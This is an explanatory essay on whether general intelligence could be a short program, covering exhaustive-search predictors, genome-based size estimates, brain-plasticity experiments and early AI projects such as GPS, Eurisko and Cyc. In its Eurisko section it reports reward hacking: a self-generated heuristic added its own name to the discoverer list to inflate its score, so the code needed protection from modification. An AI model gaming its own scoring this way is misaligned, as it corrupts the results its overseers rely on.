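1. List every program of l bits or fewer. There are 2^(l+1) − 1 of them.
2. Run each one for up to t steps to get its next bit.
3. Predict whichever bit most of them print.
4. When the real bit arrives, discard every program that printed something else or nothing at all.

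Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining programs, so the search makes at most l mistakes before it gets everything right. For l = 40, it makes at most 40 mistakes while choosing among about two trillion programs. The code would fit on a page and contains no knowledge of the world.

The trouble is that predicting each bit takes roughly 2^l × t steps. In the table, t is 1,000 and the computer performs 10^18 steps a second, about the speed of a leading supercomputer.

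| Longest program tried | Time per predicted bit |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2 nanoseconds |
| 40 bits | 2 milliseconds |
| 60 bits | 38 minutes |
| 80 bits (10 characters) | 77 years |
| 100 bits | 80 million years |

Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, AIXItl, has the same problem. By his measure it is more intelligent than any agent limited to l bits and t steps, but its running time is on the order of t × 2^l.

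### Legg's answer about time

Legg anticipated part of this reply, pointing out that his theorem still holds if the measure of complexity includes computing time. Flipping each predicted bit takes little time, so the opposing program takes hardly longer than the predictor, and a powerful predictor must still be at least about as complex as everything it can learn.

Exhaustive search is consistent with this. Suppose we measure complexity as program length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps per symbol. A sequence generated by a 40-bit program that takes 1,000 steps per symbol then has a complexity of about 50. The search that learns this sequence takes about 2^41 × 1,000 steps per symbol, so its complexity is about 51, plus a little for its own short code. The predictor is therefore more complex than the sequence, as the theorem requires, but almost all of its complexity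 is running time. The sequence it fails to predict takes more than 1,000 steps per symbol to generate, which is beyond what the search was meant to learn.

Legg's own paper gives an even stronger version: a single short program that learns every sequence whose nth bit, once n is large enough, some program can produce in fewer than 2^n steps. For the 300th bit, that allows about 10^90 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore what Legg calls "practically impossible to compute". For any sequence that a real computer could produce, the main obstacle is how long the predictor takes to run rather than the length of its code.

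Legg didn't regard this as a solution. He wrote that the problem becomes trivial if we limit the time needed to generate the sequences but not the time available to the predictor. He suggested limiting both and asking how quickly the predictor learns, but warned that this would be much harder to analyse.

Fast predictors have limits too. The LessWrong forum post *logical predictors cannot dominate their own complexity class* argues that a predictor with a given time limit can't keep up with every other predictor that has the same limit, although one with much more time might. Modern ciphers are a practical example, since a short, fast program can turn a 128-bit key into a long stream of bits. Exhaustive search would identify the key after a few hundred bits of output, but it might have to try 2^128 keys. Nobody knows a fast way to predict the stream without the key, which is why banks rely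 on such ciphers.

The output of a good cipher follows a pattern that is short and quick to produce but would take impractically long to find. People can't predict that output either, so this doesn't show that human-level intelligence needs a long program.

### Searching in a better order

One way to speed up a search is to try the most promising programs first. Leonid Levin, the mathematician who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, described a method that does this for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It gives each program computer time in proportion to its probability. If the right program has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the search takes at most about 1,000 times as long as running that program alone.

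For a program of l bits with the usual weights, this factor is again about 2^l. Hutter's method reduces it to almost 1, but must first search through proofs for an enormous, fixed amount of time. Schmidhuber admits that both methods, though optimal in theory, may be viewed as "academic exercises".

Schmidhuber's remedy is to raise the probability of a program when it solves a problem, so that later searches try it and its parts sooner. If a library of useful parts turns an 80-bit solution into a 40-bit one, the time in the table falls from 77 years to 2 milliseconds. The core program can stay short while the library, which is learned, grows to any size. But the search has to find the first useful parts without a library, so those parts must be short or someone must supply them.

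### No free lunch

Any head start of this kind helps with some problems and hurts with others. The *no-free-lunch theorems* make this precise. In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert proved that if every possible way of labelling the data is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on examples they haven't seen (50% for yes-or-no questions).

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version of this by counting. Suppose an unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range, and we know that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit those three facts, and exactly a nineteenth of them return each possible answer for 0. Most people would guess that the answer is 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), reduced to its remainder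 after division by 19, also fits the facts and returns 9.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that learning which rules to expect is itself a learning problem, and the same counting applies to it. The past success of simple rules therefore doesn't by itself justify expecting them to work again. The argument also applies to evolution. If the first creatures computed functions chosen uniformly from all possible functions, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

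In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) disagree with some researchers' conclusion that every type of problem needs its own specialised learner, which would favour Minsky's view of the mind. They argue that real data look nothing like an even sample of all possible data. At most one string of bits in 512 can be produced by a program even ten bits shorter than the string, so almost all possible datasets have no pattern to learn, but real datasets usually compress well.

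Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether neural networks favour simple patterns in general, or only the kinds their designers had in mind. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small picture, and trained networks designed for photographs on these pictures. The networks still made good predictions, and their bias towards compressible solutions accounted for nearly all of this success.

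Another test used number sequences generated from short arithmetic formulas such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained versions of the smaller model GPT-2, with random weights, also produced simpler sequences than coin tosses would. At least part of the bias toward simplicity therefore comes from the architecture, which is one of the core principles, rather than from training on human writing.

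Even if different problems needed different learners, a short program could choose among them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone who tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and picked the best could be 99% sure that its accuracy on new data would be less than 3.4 percentage points below its test accuracy. The no-free-lunch theorems are therefore weak evidence that general intelligence needs many separate mechanisms.

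### Simple in which language?

Explaining what makes real data simple is harder, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the same data differ by at most a constant, since each language can run a translator for the other. But Sterkenburg points out that this constant can be as large as we like if we choose the languages after seeing the data. He also shows that, with a suitable choice of language, any learning method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. A network's resemblance to Solomonoff's ideal therefore does little to explain why the network works.

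Ebtekar and colleagues measure a program's length relative to the information the learner already has. A program that outputs *Hamlet* can be short if it can download the text, but without internet access it has to contain the play. They prove that if Solomonoff induction has access to all the learner's existing information, another predictor can outperform it only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains further information about the data. But this also means that how short a general learner can be depends on what it can look up.

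*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises the possibility that simple patterns in data also exist partly because people decide what to measure, how to classify it and what to put into a dataset. People had already made such choices for the tables of airline delays in the experiment above and for GPT-3's training text.

Building an intelligent machine doesn't require solving the philosophical problem of induction, since people learn without having solved it. Whether a short program can be a general predictor depends on whether the patterns in our world are simple enough, in some language that designers can write down, for the program to find them quickly. Known physical laws are somewhat encouraging, because they appear to fit Hutter's only assumption, that a computer could in principle calculate the probabilities of what happens next. But even if a short law describes the whole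 universe, a particular part of it may have no short description. For example, a tiny program can print every possible 500-page book, but most of those books have no description much shorter than the book itself.

### A short program that is also fast

The theorems leave open whether a short program could learn at human level on affordable hardware. Legg's theorem rules out short predictors that learn everything, but exhaustive search shows that short predictors can learn nearly everything if time is unlimited. A practical alternative to exhaustive search needs shortcuts that suit our world. It might need a few or thousands, and no known theorem gives the number.

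Kolmogorov complexity can't settle whether general intelligence is simple enough for a small team to discover, because it ignores running time. A short program could write every possible learner of up to a million lines, give each one a fixed set of tests with a time limit, and print the best. It would take unimaginably long, but it would finish. The winning learner would have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the short search program fully describes it. Yet the learner itself might be a million lines long, and people who tried to write it directly might need thousands of insights.

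Ebtekar and colleagues similarly suggest that perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, given unlimited computation to search for good predictors. They leave open how much of the design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

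## How much of human intelligence is specified by the genome?

The human brain is a general learner that takes years, rather than millions of years, to learn. It grows from a single cell whose DNA holds a known amount of information, so several people have used the genome to estimate how long a program for general intelligence would have to be.

### From base pairs to lines of code

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so two bits are enough to record it, and the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That covers the whole body, so the brain's share must be smaller, but people disagree about how much.

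Yudkowsky says in the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* that at least 90% of the human genome's 750 megabytes is junk, which would leave at most 75. Some commenters objected that DNA with no known function may still matter. Another replied that a stretch of DNA may matter only as a spacer of a certain length, in which case it would add almost no information even if removing it did harm. The length of a genome is also a poor guide to how much design it contains. The neuroscientist Zador (2019) points out in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human.

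Carmack's figure for the brain alone was 40 megabytes, and he told Dallas Innovates that even this is "not tightly coded".

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen instead starts from the difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes, which he puts at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of that difference concerns the brain, so for the sake of argument he assumes half, or 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is as much information as 25 million words, or about 30 copies of the King James Bible. Nielsen thinks a group of people could understand that much between them, even if no individual could.

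At 40 bytes a line, these sizes convert into code as follows.

| Estimate | Megabytes | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 750 | 19 million |
| Yudkowsky, without the junk | at most 75 | at most 1.9 million |
| Carmack, brain only | 40 | 1 million |
| Nielsen, half the difference from chimpanzees | 16 | 400,000 |
| A 30,000-line program, as Carmack predicts for AGI | 1.2 | 30,000 |
| Nielsen's threshold for a really short program | 0.04 | 1,000 |

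Carmack's prediction doesn't follow from his own estimate of the brain's share of the genome. He puts that share at forty megabytes, which is about a million lines of code, more than thirty times what he expects AGI to need. He therefore has to assume that about 97% of the brain's DNA is either coded wastefully or used for things a machine can skip. That could be true, because much of this DNA must describe the chemistry that keeps neurons alive and lets them signal, but the size of the genome doesn't support the assumption.

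Nielsen's figure is the smallest partly because it counts only the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. It leaves out the genetic basis of abilities the two species share, such as seeing, remembering, planning and learning from one another, and a machine would need some version of those too. Nielsen recognises this, but guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought are in the differences. If he is wrong, the larger figures in the table are more relevant.

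The conversion to lines is also rough, because it assumes that every character of code carries eight bits. Real code is repetitive, so it carries fewer. If it carried only one bit per character, as English does, 125 million bits would fill about 3 million lines. DNA is repetitive too, which lowers the estimate by an unknown amount.

All these estimates are tiny compared with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each. It takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron from 100 billion, so a list of all the connections would need 3.7 quadrillion bits, about 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold. Nielsen uses ten numbers to describe each connection and gets 70 quadrillion bits, more than half a billion times his estimate of 125 million. The genome is too small to list every connection, so it must contain rules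 for growing a brain.

This means nobody would have to specify a brain connection by connection, but 400,000 lines is still a large program. Ten people who each wrote a hundred lines a day could type it in 400 days, so its length alone would not stop a small team that knew what to write.

But the size of a description in megabytes doesn't measure how many insights it contains. A commenter on the Yudkowsky transcript argued that one megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be much harder to understand than a billion megabytes of parts descriptions containing ten insights.

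### What the genome leaves out

Some of the information needed to build a person comes from outside the genome. DNA can't produce a brain without a living cell, and the egg supplies one with thousands of kinds of molecular machines already running.

Most of that machinery is probably not specific to intelligence, since liver cells and mice use much of it too. It is more like the Python interpreter that Karpathy's 200 lines depend on. But a length in DNA doesn't translate exactly into a length in Python. A gene can be short because it doesn't have to encode effects that chemistry produces, such as a protein folding into the right shape. A programmer might have to write more to get the same effect. But a programmer who needed only a neuron's learning rule could ignore its proteins.

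Adults learn much of what they can do from their culture. Nobody is born able to read or do algebra, and Zador notes that modern humans appeared a few hundred thousand years ago, so our species lived without writing for nearly all of its history. Because this knowledge is learned, it doesn't make the core principles of intelligence any longer, but we should expect those principles to achieve less on their own. The genome builds a brain that can absorb a culture, and a machine built on equally compact principles might also need a culture to learn from.

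Culture also can't produce human intelligence without the right brain. Yudkowsky's example was Kanzi, a bonobo who picked up human skills as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his mother. Kanzi became famous for what he learned but never came close to human ability.

A compact design can also be hard to find, just as a short cipher key can be hard to guess. Zador describes evolution as a search that ran for hundreds of millions of years over "countless quadrillions of individuals". Human designers can plan ahead, as Yudkowsky argued, and they can study a finished brain. But the genome's small size is not evidence that they will succeed quickly.

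Evolution also put knowledge about the world into the genome. Rats, for example, avoid the smell of fox urine without having to learn that foxes are dangerous. Zador argues that training an artificial network therefore corresponds to evolution and individual learning combined. If so, some of the genome holds facts that a machine could learn from data, and specifying the core principles takes less information than the genome's size suggests.

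### Squeezing a skill through a bottleneck

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection between them would take about 91,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold 200 million bits, which is more than enough for a full wiring diagram. The human genome is only about 30 times larger, but the human cortex alone has roughly 10 billion neurons. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*.

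He and his colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory later tested how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a large network that performed a task and a much smaller one that stood in for the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network produced the strength of the connection between them. The procedure had four steps:

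1. Train the large network on the task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights as closely as possible.
3. Replace the large network's weights with these approximations.
4. Repeat, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits.

Shuvaev and colleagues then measured how well the large network performed at "birth", with weights that came entirely from the small one.

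| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Correct at birth | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of thing | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights would get about 10% right on either task. Networks that played the video game *BeamRider* kept nearly all their skill when compressed about 3,500-fold. Networks that learned to make a simulated cheetah run were much harder to compress, and the main result for them used only 4.9-fold compression.

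On the photographs, the compressed networks started out better than an untrained network, but from there they improved no faster than an untrained network that had reached the same level. The experiment is therefore better evidence about spiders, which can build webs soon after birth, than about people, who are born helpless and learn for twenty years.

Compression sometimes kept what was general and dropped the rest. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, starting from the compressed photograph network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Starting from a full copy, with 92 times as many values, cut it by the same amount. The uncompressed cheetahs often moved by tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs, whereas the compressed ones ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. But compressed digit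 readers learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks trained from scratch.

These compression factors are far below the roughly 600,000 that a human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress further, because a network with a thousand times as many neurons needs only about ten more bits per label. They have not shown that a network as capable as a brain would still work after that much compression.

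The experiment also suggests that the genome has room for a brain made of many specialised mechanisms, as Minsky imagined. The small network behind the 94% digit reader contained 1,973 numbers, which take up about 63,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each. Nielsen's 125 million bits could hold nearly 2,000 skills of that size. The genome's small size is therefore weaker evidence for a single general learning method than is commonly assumed.

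### Is the cortex one learning algorithm?

We can't tell from the size of the genome whether the brain uses one method or many, so we have to look at the brain itself. Most of the argument concerns the cortex, the folded outer sheet that does much of the work of seeing, hearing, speaking and planning.

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex is built from copies of one basic unit. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the "universal learner" hypothesis to his discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. Zador notes that the visual cortex and auditory cortex are wired in much the same way, though each has its peculiarities, and suggests that one standard circuit may support most of what mammals do.

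In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes went further, claiming that the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings and is the main source of human intelligence. By his count, it has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. But he also says that nobody knows how the units work. Dozens of theories about the layers contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are toy models. If Byrnes is right, the principle is short but very hard to find, because decades of well-funded research have failed to uncover it even though researchers can dissect the cortex.

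Anatomists can also tell cortical areas apart by their local patterns of cells, and Yudkowsky mentioned 52 major areas on each side of the brain. These areas appear in nearly the same places and do the same jobs in everybody, as we would expect if each were a separate inherited mechanism. People everywhere also share some complex behaviour, including music, dance, pronouns and a taboo on incest between mother and son. Minsky relied on evidence of this kind.

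Nielsen replies that different regions could still arise from common principles. For example, a uniform learner would develop a visual area in the same place in every brain if the signals from the eyes always arrived there. Researchers can test this explanation by sending the signals somewhere else, where the visual area should then develop instead.

### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

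Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, ran a test of this kind on ferrets. When the ferrets were one day old, the researchers cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex, and removed one of the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eyes. Some of those fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex. The researchers examined the ferrets' brains after the animals had grown to adulthood with this wiring.

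In a normal visual cortex, many neurons each respond to edges at a particular angle. Neurons that respond to the same angle are grouped in patches, and in places the patches fan out around a central point like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues showed the ferrets striped patterns at different angles and recorded which parts of the cortex became active.

The auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets had developed the same kind of map. Its neurons were as selective about angles as those in a normal visual cortex. Its long-range connections had also changed. Each test point had about 12 separate patches of connected cells around it, as in the visual cortex, compared with 4 in a normal auditory cortex. But the map was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, with larger patches and only a quarter as many pinwheels per square millimetre. The normal auditory cortex of two other ferrets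 did not respond to the stripes at all.

Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur then asked whether rewired ferrets could use this cortex to see. They showed the ferrets lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served, and the ferrets reacted as they would to a light rather than a sound. The ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal. These coarse tests don't show whether a ferret could recognise an object or judge a distance with its auditory cortex.

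According to Georgia State University, where Pallas later ran a laboratory, her colleague Yuting Mao found that the visual input impaired what remained of hearing in the rewired cortex. Having to handle two senses may also explain some of the disorder in the map. Or the disorder may reflect built-in differences between the areas, which Sharma and colleagues thought limited what new input could do.

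The ferret experiments are good evidence that two sensory areas organise themselves around their input in a similar way, but weaker evidence that the whole cortex uses one algorithm. Evolution could have given the areas for sight and hearing common mechanisms that areas for language or planning don't use. The surgery also took place before fibres from the thalamus had entered the cortex, so the experiments show what a very young brain can do.

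*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* adds evidence from people. Some blind people can navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process the echoes largely in what would normally be visual cortex. Evolution is unlikely to have prepared the human visual cortex for sonar, so a flexible learning method explains this better than a dedicated mechanism does. But the visual cortex normally does much of its work locating objects in space, so even this is a fairly small change in function.

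### What is there before experience

Other experiments on ferrets, however, suggest that some of the brain's wiring is inborn. Sharma and colleagues studied neurons that respond most strongly to a certain angle, but neurons in the visual cortex also form columns that respond most strongly to one eye or the other. The Duke University neuroscientists Justin Crowley and Lawrence Katz found that these columns form before the retina can detect light. The columns looked the same even in ferrets that received signals from only one eye. Katz concluded that "the brain is not a blank slate", according to the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers find ferrets neural wiring partially inborn* (2001). Unusual experience soon after birth could still change the columns.

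The two sets of results are compatible, because genes could specify a rough layout that incoming signals then refine or, in extreme cases, override. Even people who think the brain is a universal learner accept that some structure is inherited. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* includes in this a rough initial architecture, a small library of simple circuits, and the machinery for learning and reward.

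Animals inherit some elaborate behaviour. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) lists mice that react to looming shapes, newly hatched turtles that head for the sea, and human babies that recognise face-like shapes in the womb. Zador's best example comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of different length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

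But innate behaviour doesn't have to come from the cortex. Spiders have no cortex, and they build webs and hunt without practice. This is evidence that evolution can pack complicated skills into small nervous systems, and Shuvaev and colleagues found the same with artificial ones. We can learn little from spiders about whether the human cortex contains many such skills or one method for learning new ones.

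Faces are harder to explain with a universal learner. Humans and other primates have a cortical area that responds especially to faces, and people who lose it have lasting trouble recognizing them. Zador adds that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them. A simple inherited circuit may direct a baby's attention to faces, and the cortex may then become expert at them through practice. In that case, the inherited part could be small, although a baby would still need it to learn at a normal pace.

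Zador finds the same split between innate and learned in the hippocampus, which helps animals remember where things are. Its "place cells" each become active in one spot, and together they form a map. Rat pups form such a map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate. The content of the maps is learned, because new ones form whenever the rat enters a new place.

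A uniform cortex would also leave much of the brain unexplained. Byrnes says the cortex works with other structures, including the thalamus and the basal ganglia. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* divides the brain into six main subsystems, among them the hippocampus, a reward system, and the cerebellum, which deals mostly with movement. Someone who copied the cortex's learning rule perfectly would still have to work out what goals the system should have, what it should pay attention to, and how it should store memories. That might take a few more insights or a great many, and we can't yet tell from the neuroscience which.

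AI researchers may not need to copy the brain. In 2019 Zador argued that only a machine with a structure similar to a brain's could match human abilities, and he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since far surpassed a four-year-old in language and reasoning, although nobody designed them from a map of the cortex. The genome is evidence that a fairly compact recipe for general intelligence exists, but there may be other recipes, either shorter or longer.

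## What became of the early attempts to build general intelligence?

People have been looking for a way to build general intelligence since the 1950s. Some projects relied on one general method and others on a vast store of facts, so they are a rough test of the rival views. None of them produced general intelligence, but they failed for different reasons, some of which have little to do with whether intelligence is simple.

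### Ten people and one summer

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, studying what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

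The Dartmouth proposal predicted "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems it listed, though people sometimes remember it as a promise to create AI in a summer. Its topics included both networks of artificial neurons and rules for manipulating words, so it didn't commit to a single principle.

The Dartmouth group were more clearly mistaken about computers. They accepted that existing machines might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them. The IBM 704, a leading scientific computer of the time, could do about 12,000 additions a second and hold at most 32,768 numbers in its main memory. Nielsen's digit reader has 79,510 learned numbers, so it would not have fitted in that memory. Even with enough memory, the 700 billion operations needed to train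 it would have taken nearly two years. If the group had written down the entire training method, they would still have had no practical way to test it.

The workshop took place in 1956 but produced no joint breakthrough. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought a working program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they then tried to write a program that could solve problems of any kind.

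### One method for every problem

Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, needed only thirty pages to present their General Problem Solver (GPS). Its central method, *means-ends analysis*, is short enough to write on a card:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Choose an *operator*, meaning an allowed action, that reduces this kind of difference.
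3. If the operator can't be used yet, make the conditions for using it a subgoal, and go back to step 1 for that subgoal.
4. Apply the operator and repeat until no difference remains.

A standard example is a puzzle in which a monkey stands by the door of a room, a box is by the window, and bananas hang from the middle of the ceiling, too high to reach. The monkey can walk, push the box, climb onto it, and grab the bananas when it is on the box beneath them. Somebody first has to give the program a table like this one, with the most important difference at the top.

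| Difference | Operator that reduces it |
|---|---|
| What the monkey is holding | Grab the bananas |
| Where the box is | Push the box |
| Where the monkey is | Walk, or climb onto the box |

The monkey is holding nothing and the goal is to hold the bananas, so the program selects "grab". Grabbing requires the monkey to be on the box in the middle of the room, so that becomes a subgoal. The box is in the wrong place, so the program selects "push". Pushing requires the monkey to be next to the box, which becomes another subgoal. The program selects "walk" to achieve it, and can now work back through its subgoals. The monkey walks to the window, pushes the box to the middle, climbs up and grabs the bananas.

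A person had done much of the work before the program started. If the table had ranked the monkey's position above the box's, the program would have sent the monkey to the middle of the room first, then back to the window for the box. Each new kind of problem needed its own description of states, list of operators, and table connecting operators to differences, but few problems outside puzzles and mathematics come with a complete list of permitted moves. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) examined how to describe problems to such a program. By the end of the 1960s, GPS had handled eleven kinds of task, including solving simple integrals and parsing sentences, but somebody had to translate each task by hand first.

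The tables mattered so much because they greatly reduced the number of possible sequences. With b options at every step, there are b^d possible sequences of d steps. Ten options and twenty steps give 10^20 sequences. A table that cuts the options to two at each step leaves about a million, roughly 100 trillion times fewer. The general method was the same with or without the table, so nearly all of the reduction came from knowledge that a person had supplied.

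Means-ends analysis also has trouble with problems where reaching the goal requires first moving away from it. Someone finishing a Rubik's Cube has to disturb pieces that are already in the right place, which increases the difference from the goal. A good table can allow for this, but only if its author already understands the problem.

Researchers went on to write programs for particular jobs. AI advances largely by "tackling one task after another", starting with crude programs and gradually refining them (Newell, 1983, *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*). Game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis each developed this way.

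### One man and a fleet of 96 ships

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried to write a program that would find its own knowledge instead of relying on people to supply it. His Automated Mathematician (1976) began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. One was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly broader concept may be more interesting. The program combined and varied its concepts, and reportedly arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about primes.

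Lenat watched the program run and named the concepts he recognised. After a while it produced little but trivial arithmetic. He estimated that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so a fixed set of heuristics gave a roughly fixed number of discoveries.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could modify them and invent new ones. He gave it several subjects at once, including the design of computer chips and of fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction game. At the game's 1981 tournament, each player could spend a trillion credits on up to 100 ships. Most entrants built around 20 large ones. Lenat entered 96 ships designed with Eurisko, of which 75 were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles.

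In a typical round Eurisko's fleet lost about 15 ships and destroyed 5 enemy ships. At that rate the opponent would have no ships left after four rounds, while Eurisko would still have 36. Most opponents resigned within minutes. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a different fleet.

These victories are evidence that the program could find ideas that experienced players had missed. It also carried some ideas from one subject to another. After finding that symmetrical designs worked well for chips, it used symmetry in its fleets. But the opponent in the 1981 final, a human designer, had arrived at a similar fleet. Eurisko ran at night for a total of about 1,300 hours, and Lenat intervened each morning to remove bad heuristics and add others. He credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%.

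Some of the new heuristics exploited the scoring system. One got nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture, so Lenat had to protect part of the code from modification. The larger problem was that the rules for inventing heuristics also stopped being productive, usually after about a dozen uses. Adding another layer of rules would only have postponed this problem.

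Nobody could check how much of the success came from the method, because Lenat never released the code. The LessWrong post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) complains that nobody had confirmed his results in almost thirty years and that his papers didn't make clear what the program's main loop did. The code turned up in a Stanford archive after Lenat died in 2023.

### Thirty million facts

Eurisko ran out of ideas, and Lenat concluded that people don't because they know so much about the world and can draw analogies between distant subjects. He came to regard the search for "Maxwell's equations of thought" as laziness. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a logical language so that a computer could reason with it.

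At first his team encoded encyclopedia articles, but they soon realised that they needed the knowledge an encyclopedia leaves out because every reader already has it. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Gaps in this knowledge could produce absurd results. Cyc once concluded that a melted bronze statue would still be a statue, because someone had entered that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had entered that a statue must keep its shape.

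The plan was to write knowledge into Cyc by hand until it could understand ordinary text and learn by reading. After that, it would run its own experiments. But the expected date for this learning to begin was repeatedly postponed. The progress report *CYC* put the effort by 1995 at 100 person-years, with about a million hand-written axioms.

| Year | Statements in Cyc | What Lenat expected |
|---|---|---|
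| About 1990 | 1 million | Learning by reading from about 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million, re-entered in a new language | Learning by reading within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million statements by 2007, as many as a typical person knows |
| 2015 | 15 million | 95% of the way to learning for itself |

According to *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc grew to 30 million rules over 40 years, which took 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Liu found no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse.

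Cyc found commercial uses. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the head of a company selling the technology describes work for banks and for the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type a query to find patients for clinical studies. These jobs are useful, but they resemble the work of earlier "expert systems", which apply hand-written rules to one specialised field.

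Cyc was a fairly direct test of Lenat's hypothesis. In the early 1990s he thought that about 10 million facts would be enough for Cyc to learn more easily by reading than from its staff. Cyc grew to three times that number, but people still had to check every new entry by hand. Understanding English was the main obstacle. In a 2006 trial, a system that converted English sentences into Cyc's language got about half of them right.

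Cyc ran into the same explosion of possibilities as GPS. With millions of statements to combine, its general reasoning program was too slow for most questions, so the staff wrote more than a thousand specialised programs, each good at a narrow type of inference. They found that Cyc ran faster with the most general program switched off, and in 2010 they stopped using that program for good. The project began with the idea that knowledge was the missing ingredient, but it ended up needing a large collection of mechanisms too.

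### Would faster computers have saved them?

GPS relied on a short general method and Cyc on an enormous store of facts, so they seem to count against opposite views of intelligence. But in both cases people had to supply by hand what modern systems learn from data, and the computers of the time were not powerful enough for learning on that scale.

Speed alone would not have helped GPS much. With ten options at each step, a computer a billion times faster can search only nine steps further in the same time. Faster computers help far more if a program uses them to learn which options are worth trying. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this for chess in 2017 by combining search with a neural network that had learned from games against itself. GPS is therefore good evidence that a general search method needs knowledge, but poor evidence against a general learning method.

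Lenat rejected learning from scratch because he thought a program could learn only things close to what it already knew. Language models have since acquired a great deal of common sense from text without any hand-written facts, which is stronger evidence against his premise than Cyc's own failure. But nobody could have trained such a model in 1984, while writing facts by hand was slow but possible. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. A Cray X-MP, one of the fastest computers of 1984, could do about 800 million a second and would have needed 12 million years.

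Weak computers are less of an excuse for Cyc's later years, because Cycorp had modern machines in the 2010s and Cyc still didn't begin to learn for itself. Much of the problem was probably that it stored knowledge as logical statements written by people. That fits the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using growing computing power tend to beat hand-built knowledge.

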